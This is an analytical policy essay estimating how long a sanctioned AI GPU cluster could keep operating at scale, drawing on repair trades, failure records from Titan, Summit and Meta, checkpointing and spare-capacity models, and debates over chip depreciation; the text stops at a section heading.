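The first firm tests repaired chips in a room that can hold 256 servers, under conditions like those in a customer's data centre. The firms' services include software testing, repairs to fans and circuit boards, diagnosis and repair of memory faults, and replacement of broken parts.

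Repairing an H100 costs about 3–5% as much as buying one of the newer B200 chips in a smuggled eight-GPU server. Such a server cost more than 3 million yuan, or more than 375,000 yuan per GPU.

People in the industry told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how heavily it is used and how well it is maintained. If those were average times at a constant failure rate, every 100 GPUs would need 20 to 50 repairs a year. That is far above the rate of permanent failure in Western clusters, but repairs include replacing worn fans and might include fixing faults that a large company would clear with a reset. The estimate also comes from people who mostly see broken chips, some of which reached China second-hand or by rough routes.

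At those rates, the two firms together could maintain between 17,000 and 42,000 GPUs if they worked at full capacity and their repairs succeeded. The report doesn't give a success rate or the lifespan of a repaired chip. Both firms spoke anonymously and have an interest in promoting their business. They may be the largest of the dozen firms in the trade, so multiplying their capacity by six would probably overstate the total.

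Losing the maker's warranty mainly affects newer GPUs. Nvidia normally replaces a defective GPU for three years after sale, and after that the owner has to pay for a repair or replacement anyway. Titan's failures peaked later than that, when the machine was about three and a half years old.

### Which faults need a new chip

Whether a workshop can repair a GPU depends mostly on whether the fault is inside the chip package, the sealed unit that holds the processor. The table gives a rough breakdown.

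| Fault | Usual remedy | New chip needed? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU stops responding, or a link slows down | Reset or restart | No |
| A few bad memory cells | The GPU stops using them | No |
| Broken fan, connector or power supply | Ordinary spare, or a part from another server | No |
| Failed resistor or other small part on the board | Soldering in a workshop | Usually not |
| Failed baseboard | Board repair, or a board from another server | No, but eight GPUs stand idle until someone fixes it |
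| Failed HBM stack | Another GPU | Yes |
| Dead processor | Another GPU | Yes |

Titan's resistor was in the fourth row. Oak Ridge decided that repairing it was impractical, but the lab had no experience repairing thousands of circuit boards and could still get some new GPUs. A workshop that solders boards every day might find the same repair routine once somebody had identified the resistor.

Memory used to be easier to replace. On Titan's GPUs, as on most gaming cards, the memory chips sat on the circuit board around the processor, where a skilled technician can unsolder one and fit another. An H100's HBM stacks are in the same package as the processor, joined to it by thousands of microscopic connections. Replacing a stack would require a chip-packaging plant's equipment and a supply of HBM. The Shenzhen firms may therefore repair memory by fixing the circuits around the package or by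 making the GPU avoid its bad memory cells, but Reuters didn't specify their methods.

Most HBM faults don't need a new stack. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, followed the 27,756 V100 GPUs in Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer from January 2020 to May 2022. These GPUs use an earlier generation of HBM and have no spare rows, so they retire small sections of faulty memory, called pages. In that time 1,011 GPUs retired at least one page, but only 112 had a double-bit error. Thirty-three of those had more than one, and Oak Ridge took 11 of the 33 out of service.

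Eleven GPUs is only about 0.02% a year, not counting those the laboratory removed for other reasons. GPUs with repeat errors were easy to spot because half of the repeat errors came within 20 hours of the previous one on the same GPU. Operators can therefore remove a bad GPU after losing only a few jobs, and keep the rest.

Oles and colleagues found that memory errors on Summit were associated with high and rapidly changing power use, but not significantly with high temperatures. GPUs that had worked harder over their lives were also more prone to these errors. An operator short of spares might therefore reduce memory errors by capping its GPUs' power, though this would slow them somewhat. Nobody tried this on Summit.

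When a package fails, its owner can still use the rest of the module for parts. Operators can also move complete GPU modules between servers fairly easily, and Summit's staff sometimes did so for reliability reasons. An operator can therefore replace a failed GPU in one server with a working one from a server whose baseboard has died.

### Losing drivers, firmware and technical support

The Reuters report describes H100s and A100s in China that had been running around the clock for years, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim that smuggled data centres can't function without its support.

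A machine can become more reliable when its software changes less often. Many of Blue Waters' failures in its first years came from software, particularly from installing new releases. Later the staff updated the software much less often, and servers failed about once a day in the final year that Bode and colleagues studied, compared with an average of twice a day over the machine's lifetime. The machine's simpler workload by then may explain part of the drop.

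Oak Ridge updated the operating system on its Summit supercomputer in August 2021. In the following months, the GPUs logged 35,554 failed attempts to retire bad memory, compared with 237 in the 20 months before the update. Almost all of the failures came from a handful of users' programs. Oles and colleagues think the update probably made these errors possible and that the GPUs themselves were mostly healthy.

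Operators can also work around some hardware faults by changing their programs. Three times, programs on Blue Waters triggered bursts of errors in one manufacturer's memory modules because repeated writing to some cells disturbed neighbouring cells. Staff stopped the errors each time by slightly changing the program or the way they compiled it.

A cut-off operator normally can't fix faults in the maker's firmware, the code stored on the device itself. Unless the maker ties the software to a particular device, the operator could still copy new versions from a customer abroad, which is much easier than smuggling a part. Old drivers become a bigger problem when the operator wants to run new AI software written for later drivers, or to add newer chips to the same cluster.

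Expert diagnosis is harder to copy than a driver. Oak Ridge had help from Nvidia and Cray, and still took more than a year after failures began to rise to identify the resistor as the cause. A laboratory working alone would have known from its logs which GPUs were failing and that failures were worst in the hot positions. But it might never have traced them to a small component outside the chip, and would then have scrapped thousands of good processors.

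## How many working chips does a large training run need?

A training run can continue after losing many of its chips, as long as the remaining ones can hold the model and the operator accepts slower progress. In a test at Meta, one copy of a model with several trillion parameters occupied 8,192 GPUs. The job ran twelve copies on about 98,000 GPUs to train the model faster.

Losing 1% of the chips can therefore reduce output by much more or much less than 1%. Suppose 1,000 GPUs fail at random in a cluster of 100,000, with eight GPUs in each server. The failed GPUs would be spread across about 970 servers, so an operator that can only use complete servers loses nearly 8% of its capacity. Technicians can reduce the loss to about 1% by moving working GPUs between the damaged servers. If the operator has 970 standby servers, the job loses no capacity. But if there are no standbys and the software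 needs every original server, a single failed GPU stops the job.

### From a dead chip to a running job

When a GPU dies in a synchronous run, the others soon have to wait for results that will never arrive. Salpekar and colleagues measured how long Meta's jobs took to recover:

1. **Finding the fault.** Meta's newer software waits 60 seconds before treating a silent GPU as failed. A separate tool then looks for the faulty server. In a trial with about 1,500 deliberate faults, it picked the right server 97.8% of the time.
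2. **Replacing the server.** This takes up to five minutes if the job gives up all its GPUs and requests a new set. It is much faster if standby servers are already waiting.
3. **Rebuilding the connections.** All the GPUs have to set up communication with each other again. This took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
4. **Loading the checkpoint.** Each GPU loads its part of the last saved copy. The time for this barely grows with the size of the job.
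5. **Restarting.** The first training step can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one.

Together these steps took up to ten minutes at about 100,000 GPUs. The individual timings are uncertain because Meta didn't have the resources to repeat such large tests.

Recovery can take far longer without good automation. *SIGMA* (2025) describes how a Microsoft team trained a model on 2,048 chips of a new type. At first, jobs could hang for more than 30 minutes before anything reported a fault, and recovery took 2.5 hours on average. The team eventually cut recovery time to under ten minutes. An operator that replaced its Nvidia chips with a new domestic design might have to go through the same process.

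Some failures don't require a standby server. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites ByteDance's finding that restarting training on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs. In another study, on 256 GPUs, the figure was 73%.

### How often to save

A job that saves its state too often wastes time saving, while one that saves too rarely has to repeat a lot of work after each failure. The best compromise is approximately

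interval between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, trace this rule to a 1974 paper by Young.

Epoch AI applies it to Meta's Llama 3.1 run, in which saving took about 2.5 seconds and failures came about three hours (10,800 seconds) apart:

√(2 × 2.5 × 10,800) = 232 seconds

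So the job should save about every four minutes. Saving then takes 1.1% of the time. Each failure destroys two minutes of work on average, and redoing the lost work takes another 1.1% in total. The two losses are always equal at the best interval.

If failures came every 18 minutes and saving still took 2.5 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints would be 73 seconds, and the total loss would be about 7%, not counting recovery time. Saxena and colleagues derived a more exact rule that includes recovery time, and it gives 94 seconds if each recovery takes ten minutes. With either interval, recovery would take much more time than checkpointing.

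### Meta's test at 98,000 GPUs

Meta estimates a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. If each failure stopped the whole job for ten minutes, eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would be useful. The true share would be lower, because the job also has to repeat work after loading an old checkpoint.

Salpekar and colleagues propose restarting only the affected part of the job. The software divides the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model and train on different data. The groups combine their results after every step. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the others continue, then copies the current model from a healthy group. This copying makes frequent checkpoints less important. Meta's software writes a permanent one only every 100 steps, or about 33 minutes.

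With twelve groups, Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a failure stops everything for three minutes and then leaves eleven groups working for seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

(Their printed formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.)

The 80% figure comes from a single test in which Meta deliberately stopped one group. The whole job stalled for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. Those measured times would give about 72%, and the 80% seems to depend on two software fixes that Meta had not yet tested at this scale.

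The results also depend heavily on the failure rate. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) projects one failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs from the Llama 3 data, but the rate would be only one every 50 minutes if Meta's 32,000-GPU job is the better guide.

| Time between failures | Useful time if the whole job restarts | Useful time if one group restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
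| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |

Restarting one group at a time makes the amount of data vary from step to step, which could harm the model. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs and found no clear difference in final quality, even when it removed three groups at once for thousands of steps. It is uncertain whether this holds for much larger models.

If an operator has no replacements, one dead GPU can idle the other 8,191 in its group. The operator could instead break up that group and use its 1,023 undamaged servers as standbys for the other eleven groups. Training would slow by about 8%, but the operator wouldn't lose another group until the standbys ran out.

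### How much spare capacity?

The largest published estimate comes from a study of the Delta supercomputer, in which Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs with a 1% chance of a GPU failure per hour. The job needed 160 extra GPUs (20%) if recovery took 40 minutes, but only 5% extra if it took five minutes.

These extra GPUs cover for machines that are being rebooted. Delta's servers averaged 67 hours between errors and took 0.3 hours to return to service, so they were available 99.5% of the time. A sanctioned operator would also need replacements for dead chips.

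The 20% also looks high. If the 1% applies to each GPU, eight fail every hour and about five are out of service at any moment, which is less than 1% of the job. The requirement comes close to 20% only if every failure takes out a whole eight-GPU server and the operator wants enough spares for the worst hour of the month.

Simulations in *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) suggest that far fewer spares are needed. For a job on 4,096 servers, 32 extra servers were enough in the simulations, although the paper's recommended total of 4,160 implies 64, which is still only 1.6% of the job's size. Adding more spares made little difference, while the recovery time after each failure mattered a lot.

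The simulation uses hypothetical inputs, and most of its failed servers return to service after a two-hour automated repair or a two-day manual one. The assumed failure rates imply about 70 server failures a day, so 64 spares would run out within a day if none of the failed servers returned.

*SIGMA* also shows how much a small reserve depends on repairs. Microsoft's cluster kept about 3.4% of its capacity as backups, which was enough partly because the team had cut the time to return a faulty server to service from 116 hours to 12, with help from the hardware repair systems of Microsoft's cloud division. At the old speed, the same failures would have left almost ten times as many servers out of service.

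Pattabiraman and colleagues describe a pool of standby servers that do other work until the training job needs them, though there is a delay while that work stops. Training runs on the Aurora supercomputer in the United States start with some extra servers, according to *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026). The software automatically swaps one in if a server crashes or starts producing invalid numbers, which would otherwise spoil the saved model.

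### Adapting to a shrinking cluster

#### Smaller runs

The simplest response to losing chips is to train on the remaining ones for longer. If interruptions take up the same share of time, a 90-day run would last about 112 days on 80% of the chips.

In practice, the delay would be shorter because a smaller job fails less often. Suppose a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and each failure stops everything for ten. With 80,000 GPUs, failures come every 22.5 minutes, and 56% of the time is useful instead of 44%. The smaller job does exactly as much useful work:

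80,000 × 56% ≈ 100,000 × 44%

On these assumptions, the operator could set aside 20,000 GPUs as spares without reducing useful work. With 50,000 GPUs, the job would do 81% as much work as at full size. But if failures came every 50 minutes at full size, cutting the job by 20% would reduce useful work by 16%. A smaller job would probably also recover faster, because its GPUs take less time to reconnect.

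#### Better software

An operator can also recover from failures faster by improving its software, without buying hardware. *PHOENIX* (2026) replaced failed servers with reserved ones and restored training in about 40 seconds, in tests on up to 512 GPUs. Kim and colleagues' system keeps the model in memory when the training program crashes, so it doesn't have to reload a checkpoint. On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best alternatives. In a simulation with 131,072 GPUs, over 95% of the time was useful, but the simulation covered only failures that leave the hardware usable.

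Groups of chips can also train more independently, so that a failure in one group disturbs the others less. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tests this approach with simulated failures. In a scenario with 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds, training kept 88% of its normal throughput. The experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence about the largest ones.

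Lee and colleagues propose another approach, in which several groups receive the same data so that if one fails, another can supply its results. This requires two to three times as much computation. It may be worthwhile with 600,000 GPUs, where they project a failure every five minutes, but an operator short of chips would do better to run a smaller job.

#### Inference instead of training

Inference means using a finished model, for example to answer questions or write code. One server or a small group of servers can usually handle each request, so a failed GPU interrupts only the requests on those machines. The operator can send new requests to other servers and loses little more than the failed GPU's share of the output.

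About 97% of Delta's GPU jobs used four GPUs or fewer, and Cui and colleagues concluded that the machine's failures didn't significantly affect small jobs that could recover from errors. A cluster too unreliable for a huge training run could therefore still serve customers, generate training data or run AI agents that do research. A cut-off intended to stop large training runs would leave most of the capacity for this work intact.

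### Switches, cables, storage, power and cooling

The equipment around the GPUs fails less often, but one failure can stop many more machines. The Delta supercomputer had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years, none caused by a GPU. Three began in the network, two began in the file system, one followed a power fluctuation during a tornado, and two were for maintenance. The cooling system caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, but a cooling plant that stayed broken would shut down everything it served.

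Optical links, which carry data between servers as light, are the most numerous of these parts. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reproduces an industry slide of unknown origin that assumes optical transceivers, the devices at each end of a link, average 10 million hours between permanent failures and 300,000 hours between brief dropouts. At those rates, a cluster with a million transceivers would have about 880 permanent failures a year, or 0.09% of the total, and a dropout every 18 minutes. The slide's own figures for whole clusters don't match these assumptions.

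The failure rate was higher at Alibaba, where about 0.057% of the links between servers and their first switch failed each month, or 0.7% a year. Even at that rate, spares for 5% of the links would last about seven years.

Which of this equipment an operator could still buy depends on who joins the sanctions. The table is a rough assessment for an operator cut off by the United States and its allies but able to buy from Chinese companies.

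| Equipment | Suppliers outside the sanctioning countries | What would be hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Optical transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink and other large Chinese makers | Some of the chips inside, which often come from American companies |
| Network switches | Huawei, H3C and Ruijie | The fastest switching chips, and Nvidia's own switches |
| Storage drives | Chinese drive makers using YMTC's memory | Little |
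| Power supplies and backup power | Many Chinese makers | Units built to fit a particular server |
| Cooling | Many Chinese makers of pumps, fans and chillers | Parts shaped to fit a particular GPU module |

Nvidia's proprietary networking is the main exception. Only Nvidia makes the switches for NVLink, which connects all the GPUs in a rack in newer systems. An operator would have to take replacement switches from other machines or buy them through smugglers. The network between servers is easier to replace because it can run on Ethernet, a standard that many companies support. Meta's 98,000-GPU test used Ethernet. An operator changing from another type of network would still have to rewire and retune its cluster.

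Most alternative suppliers are Chinese, so sanctions would be much stricter if China helped enforce them, as it might under an international agreement on AI. Operators could probably still buy ordinary pumps, fans and drives through intermediaries, as Russia has done with aircraft parts. Far fewer companies make high-speed switches and transceivers, so an operator expecting such a cut-off would have good reason to stock them along with spare GPUs.

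## How long could a sanctioned AI cluster keep operating at scale?

A sanctioned operator with 100,000 GPUs would probably keep 80% of them available for large training runs for roughly four to seven years. That falls to less than two years if technicians can't move working GPUs out of broken servers or can't repair the boards that hold them.

"Operating at scale" here means that the operator can still use at least 80% of the original chips in a single training run. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, because a smaller cluster can do the same job more slowly, so the results table also gives the time until the share falls to 50%.

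### When one dead GPU idles eight

Suppose the cluster has 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each, and all deliveries and outside repairs stop. GPUs fail permanently at a constant rate r of 1%, 3% or 9% a year. Operating records support the two lower rates, and 9% is the pessimistic case.

If technicians can't move GPUs between servers, a server leaves the cluster as soon as any of its eight GPUs dies. The share of GPUs still usable after t years is

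exp(−8rt)

which reaches 80% after

t = ln(1/0.8) / 8r = 0.223 / 8r

That is 2.8 years at a rate of 1%, 0.9 years at 3% and 0.3 years at 9%.

If technicians can move GPUs freely between servers, the factor of eight drops out of the formula. The cluster then falls to 80% of its original capacity after 22 years at a 1% annual failure rate, 7.4 years at 3% and 2.5 years at 9%.

The gap is large because most of the GPUs in broken servers still work. At a failure rate of 3% a year, about 2,950 GPUs fail in the first year, spread over about 2,670 servers. Without swapping, about 18,400 working GPUs in those servers sit idle. Technicians could dismantle the 370 servers with the most failed GPUs and use their working GPUs to repair the others. That takes about 2,300 swaps in the year, or six a day. At three hours per swap, two or three technicians could do it.

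Even if clumsy work ruined one GPU in every ten removed, the cluster would still take 6.7 years to fall to 80%, instead of 7.4.

Swapping makes the cluster last eight times as long, and a failure rate of 1% rather than 9% makes it last nine times as long. To predict how long a rival's cluster will last, a government therefore needs to know about the rival's repair staff as much as about its chips.

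### Do rack-sized systems make swapping harder?

Newer AI chips mostly come in larger units. According to Epoch AI's chip sales data, most of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs go into the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The GPUs sit in 18 removable trays of four.

How long a cluster can keep 80% of its GPUs running depends on how many go out of service when one fails. At an annual failure rate of 3%, the cluster falls to 80% after 7.4 years if technicians can replace single GPUs, 3.7 years if they have to replace a pair together with its processor, and 1.9 years if they can only exchange whole trays. If one failed GPU idled its entire rack, the cluster would fall to 80% in 38 days.

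That last case is unlikely, because the trays, which hold four GPUs each, slide out, and a technician should be able to complete one rack with trays from another. Replacing a single GPU is probably harder than in an older server, where each GPU is a separate module bolted to the baseboard, because in the rack design two GPUs and a processor share a board. There seems to be no public account of an owner rebuilding such racks without Nvidia's help, so the 1.9-year figure is the safer one for a Blackwell cluster.

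### Spares, repairs and replacements

A 5% stock of spares for this cluster is 5,000 GPUs. They would cost $125 million at $25,000 each, Epoch AI's estimate of the average price of Nvidia's previous generation. If GPUs can be swapped freely, this stock postpones the 80% point by five years at an annual failure rate of 1%, by 1.7 years at 3% and by seven months at 9%.

Without swapping, the operator would have to spend the same money on 625 complete spare servers, which would add only two and a half months at 3%.

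Repairs work differently, because they slow the decline from the start. If workshops can restore half of the failed GPUs, they halve the effective failure rate and double the time to 80%, to 15 years at a 3% annual failure rate. That would take about 1,500 repairs a year, which is plausible because the two Shenzhen repair firms that spoke to Reuters claimed a combined capacity of up to 8,400 a year. The 50% success rate is a guess, though, and no workshop can fix a dead processor. Some of the failures behind the 3% rate were probably faults that a reset would clear, and counting those as repairs would count them twice.

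Replacements can stop the decline altogether. If the operator obtains m GPUs a year, the cluster never falls below 80% as long as

m ≥ 0.8 × r × 100,000

or 800 GPUs a year at a failure rate of 1%, 2,400 at 3% and 7,200 at 9%. At the mid-2025 price of smuggled B200s, 2,400 GPUs would cost about 900 million yuan, or $125 million. Smugglers reportedly moved $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in part of 2025 alone. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, relays a prediction by the research firm Alpine Macro that the black market will go on filling China's shortfalls.

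At a 3% annual loss rate, deliveries of 1,000 GPUs a year would extend the time before the cluster falls to 80% of its original size from 7.4 to 12 years, even though holding it at 80% would take 2,400 a year. At a 9% loss rate, the same deliveries would add only four months.

Newer chips won't fit into the old servers, so the operator would have to add them as separate machines that run at a different speed. In a synchronous run, the faster chips would sit idle until the slower ones finished, unless engineers divided the work unevenly. Domestic chips have the same problem and also need their own software. An operator might do better to use the new machines for separate work and let the old cluster shrink.

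### Parts other than the GPU

All these figures assume that GPU failures limit how long a cluster can keep running. That may be wrong, because about 2% of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed each month, mostly from baseboard failures that the vendor usually had to repair.

If half of those crashes left a baseboard that the operator couldn't fix, the cluster would lose 12% of its baseboards a year and fall to 80% after 1.9 years, whether its GPUs failed at 1% or 9%. To stay above 80% for four years, the operator would need 26 spare boards for every 100 servers, or about 3,200 in total. A board is much simpler than a GPU, and Chinese workshops already repair circuit boards, so an estimate of half is probably too pessimistic for an operator in China, though it may not be for one elsewhere.

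The network needs constant maintenance too. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an extreme case, a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in sealed capsules on the seabed. Nobody could reach a failed part until a ship raised the capsule. They judged power and cooling manageable and the network the worst obstacle, because technicians in ordinary data centres constantly reseat transceivers, clean fibres and replace failed links. They thought a rich state could get round this with redundant links and spare capacity, though it would lose a lot of time.

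A sanctioned operator on land is much better placed, because it loses new parts and the maker's engineers but keeps its own technicians. They can still clean a fibre or reseat a connector, which fixes many of these faults without a new part.

A Microsoft experiment on the seabed offers a little evidence on how machines fare when nobody touches them. The company sank a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney in 2018 and raised it two years later. Fewer than 1% of the servers had failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Teague and colleagues report that Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people bumping into things. The servers had no GPUs, so the failure rate doesn't carry over to an AI cluster, but the result suggests that an operator should swap parts only when it has to.

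### A defect that appears late

A constant failure rate is the assumption most likely to be wrong over several years. On the Titan supercomputer, failures stayed very low for about three years before faulty resistors began to destroy thousands of GPUs.

Suppose a similar defect causes failures at 3% a year for three years and 20% a year afterwards. With free swapping, the accumulated loss term reaches 0.09 after three years and has to reach 0.223 for the cluster to fall to 80%, so the total time is

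3 + (0.223 − 0.09) / 0.20 = 3.7 years

At a 20% failure rate, a 5% stock of spares adds only three months. Workshops that could repair half of the failed units would add more than a year. If the fault were as simple as Titan's faulty resistor, the workshops might repair nearly all the failed units once someone had identified the fault.

### The estimates side by side

Each cell gives the years until the cluster falls to 80% of its original size, then the years until it falls to 50%. The changes listed below the free-swapping row are not cumulative.

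| Case | 1% a year | 3% a year | 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swapping | 2.8 / 8.7 | 0.9 / 2.9 | 0.3 / 1.0 |
| No swapping, 5% spare servers | 3.4 / 9.3 | 1.1 / 3.1 | 0.4 / 1.0 |
| Technicians can swap only trays of four GPUs | 5.6 / 17 | 1.9 / 5.8 | 0.6 / 1.9 |
| Free swapping | 22 / 69 | 7.4 / 23 | 2.5 / 7.7 |
| … with 5% spare GPUs | 27 / 74 | 9.1 / 25 | 3.0 / 8.3 |
| … with half of dead GPUs repaired | 45 / 139 | 15 / 46 | 5.0 / 15 |
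| … with 1,000 replacements a year | Never | 12 / 46 | 2.8 / 9.2 |
| … but 12% of baseboards lost a year | 1.9 / 5.8 | 1.9 / 5.8 | 1.9 / 5.8 |
| … but failures rise to 20% after three years | 4.0 / 6.3 | 3.7 / 6.0 | 2.5 / 5.1 |

The figures above ten years mean only that random GPU failures would not be what stopped the cluster. They are not forecasts, since nobody has run a GPU cluster under constant training for that long, and something else in the building would probably fail first.

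For servers of eight GPUs, the evidence favours the rows that assume free swapping. Staff at Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer moved GPU modules between servers, and a repair trade in China handles the same kind of hardware every day. An operator facing the loss of 18,400 working GPUs would have a strong reason to learn how to swap them.

Evidence on manufacturing defects also supports the lower failure rates. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), a study of a large computing fleet, estimates that defects missed by factory tests cause 0.5% of chips to be replaced over their lifetime, whatever the type of chip. That is at least ten times what the industry expects, but only 500 chips in a cluster of 100,000. The estimate excludes wear and damage, so it is a minimum for total replacements.

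Titan's record is less alarming for its coolest GPUs. Goedecke points out that more than 95% of GPUs in the bottom cage of each cabinet survived three years. At six years, survival was above 90% in the lowest positions of that cage and above 60% in the highest. That means yearly losses of at most 1.8% in the best positions and 8.5% in the worst, including failures caused by the faulty resistor. A well-cooled cluster with a hidden defect might therefore do better than the last row of the table.

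For a competent operator with eight-GPU servers, reasonable bounds are therefore 3.7 years, if a defect appears late, and 7.4 years, if GPUs fail at a steady 3% a year. The two realistic bad outcomes are both 1.9 years, one where technicians can only exchange trays and the other where they can't get baseboards repaired. In the table, the cluster falls to 80% within a year only if GPUs fail at 3% a year and the operator has no spares and can't swap parts, or if they fail at 9% a year and technicians can swap nothing smaller than a tray.

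### Published estimates of attrition

Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock of Nvidia computing power includes the closest thing to a published attrition model for existing AI chips. It assumes GPU lifespans follow a bell curve with an average of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. On that curve, 2% of GPUs have failed after two years, 9% after three and 25% after four. A cluster with free swapping would fall to 80% after 3.7 years, the same as in the late-defect case above, and to 50% after five. Without swapping, it would reach 80% after 2.1 years.

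The five-year average is roughly midway between two figures for the average time between failures per GPU, 2.9 years from a study of Titan and about nine years implied by Meta's Llama 3 log. Epoch AI notes that many of these failures didn't destroy the chip, so both figures are lower bounds on the lifespan, and their midpoint isn't a best guess. If H100s last at least nine years on average, five years is too short for them, unless they wear out later in a way that Meta's 54-day log couldn't capture.

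Epoch AI tested average chip lifespans of three and nine years and found almost no effect on its results, with the stock growing 2.3-fold a year in both cases. In a stock growing that fast, chips more than five years old make up under 2% of the total, so it hardly matters how many of them have failed. The test therefore supports Epoch AI's growth estimate but doesn't show which lifespan is right. In a country whose stock has stopped growing, the lifespan would largely determine how many chips still work.

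Other published figures mostly rely on the same two records, Titan's failures from a defective resistor and the log of interruptions to Llama 3's training, so they are not independent estimates. At the yearly rate of 0.3 that *GATE* takes from Titan, a cluster would fall to 80% in nine months. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) assumes that AI chips last about three years and cites studies of Titan and Llama 3. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years in its other work on chip sales.

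### Would the cluster fall behind before it wore out?

For an operator that wants to compete with the world's leading AI companies, wear is a less urgent problem than the fact that those companies keep buying chips.

Total computing power from Nvidia chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year between 2019 and 2024, according to Epoch AI. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew faster, by a factor of roughly four a year over the past decade. The table assumes a cluster that matches the frontier on the day of the cut-off, loses 3% of its GPUs a year and can swap parts freely between machines.

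| Years after the cut-off | GPUs still working | Relative size if the frontier grows 2.3 times a year | Relative size if it grows 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 42% | 24% |
| 2 | 94% | 18% | 6% |
| 3 | 91% | 8% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 86% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Wear hardly affects the last two columns. Even if no GPU ever failed, the cluster would be at only 8% of the frontier after three years, because the frontier grows 2.3-fold a year. That growth shrinks the cluster's relative position about 28 times as fast as a 3% annual failure rate does. Wear has nearly as large an effect only at a 9% annual failure rate with no swapping. So if the aim is to keep a rival behind the frontier, refusing to service old chips adds little to an embargo on new ones.

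Chips have stayed in use for frontier training for a few years after release. Epoch AI analyzed 149 large AI models and measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. The median was 3.9 years for the five designs since Nvidia's V100, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years, and 2.6 years for seven older designs.

Companies publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes these times too long. But Epoch AI also left out any chip that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since it might train more. This makes the times too short, because it removes the designs with the most use still ahead of them. With only five modern designs in the sample, one or two omissions could shift the median noticeably.

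On this measure, the period of frontier use also starts when a chip is released, not when it is bought, so a country that bought its cluster two years after the chip's release would have about two years left.

Developers retired these chips from frontier work because better ones were on sale, but the chips kept running. The A100 first shipped in June 2020, and customers were still renting A100s in December 2025. A sanctioned developer can also keep training on old chips for longer than its competitors would, though its runs would be slower or smaller.

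Software can partly make up for wear and age. According to Alpine Macro's note, as Ma reports it, later software made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. An operator that lost 20% of its GPUs could restore its original output by making its programs 25% faster. An older chip will already have some of its software gains when the cut-off comes, and the operator would have to find or copy the rest without Nvidia.

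### The dispute over accounting lifetimes

Investors have argued since 2025 about how long AI chips last, and people discussing sanctions often cite figures from both sides. The argument is about depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life. A longer life means lower yearly costs and higher reported profits. Kshirsagar gives the example of Microsoft spending $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure, half of it on computing hardware. That $40 billion of hardware costs about $13 billion a year when spread over three years, and about half that over six.

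Companies have lengthened their depreciation schedules. Amazon moved from three years to four in 2020, and by 2023 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all used six, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Among smaller companies that rent out GPUs, CoreWeave used six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. *Resetting GPU depreciation* predicted that the large companies would settle on five, and that a GPU would spend its first two years on training, the next two answering users' queries and the last two on less urgent work.

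Critics think these lives are too long. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports that a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates thinks the hardware is worthless in as little as three years. Nvidia defended lives of four to six years in a November 2025 statement, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

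CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a follow-up to Kshirsagar's post, makes the most detailed case against long chip lives, based on prices. It reports that H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025, and that an A100 cost $1.35 an hour. It argues that rents had dropped to little more than running costs, and that a data centre short of electricity will switch off its old chips once newer ones do far more work per watt.

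Electricity alone can't explain those rents. Teague and colleagues put the total power draw of a 100,000-H100 cluster at about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per GPU. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each GPU's electricity costs 15 cents an hour, a fourteenth of the H100's rent. Staff, buildings and networks cost money too, but those costs would have to be very high before an owner saved money by scrapping a working H100.

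More importantly, a sanctioned operator can't replace its old chips with better ones. Scarcity makes old chips more valuable, which is presumably why owners in China pay up to $2,800 to repair one. Even if the critics are right about American companies' profits, they may be wrong about how long a sanctioned cluster would run.

Some critics do claim that the chips physically break. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in the AFP report, said they run so hot that "sometimes the equipment just burns out". The same report cites the 9% failure rate from Meta's Llama training as support. But even if 9% of the GPUs really died each year, 76% would still work after three years, which contradicts the report's claim that AI chips last two or three years.

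### "Only a few years": the assumption in a draft treaty

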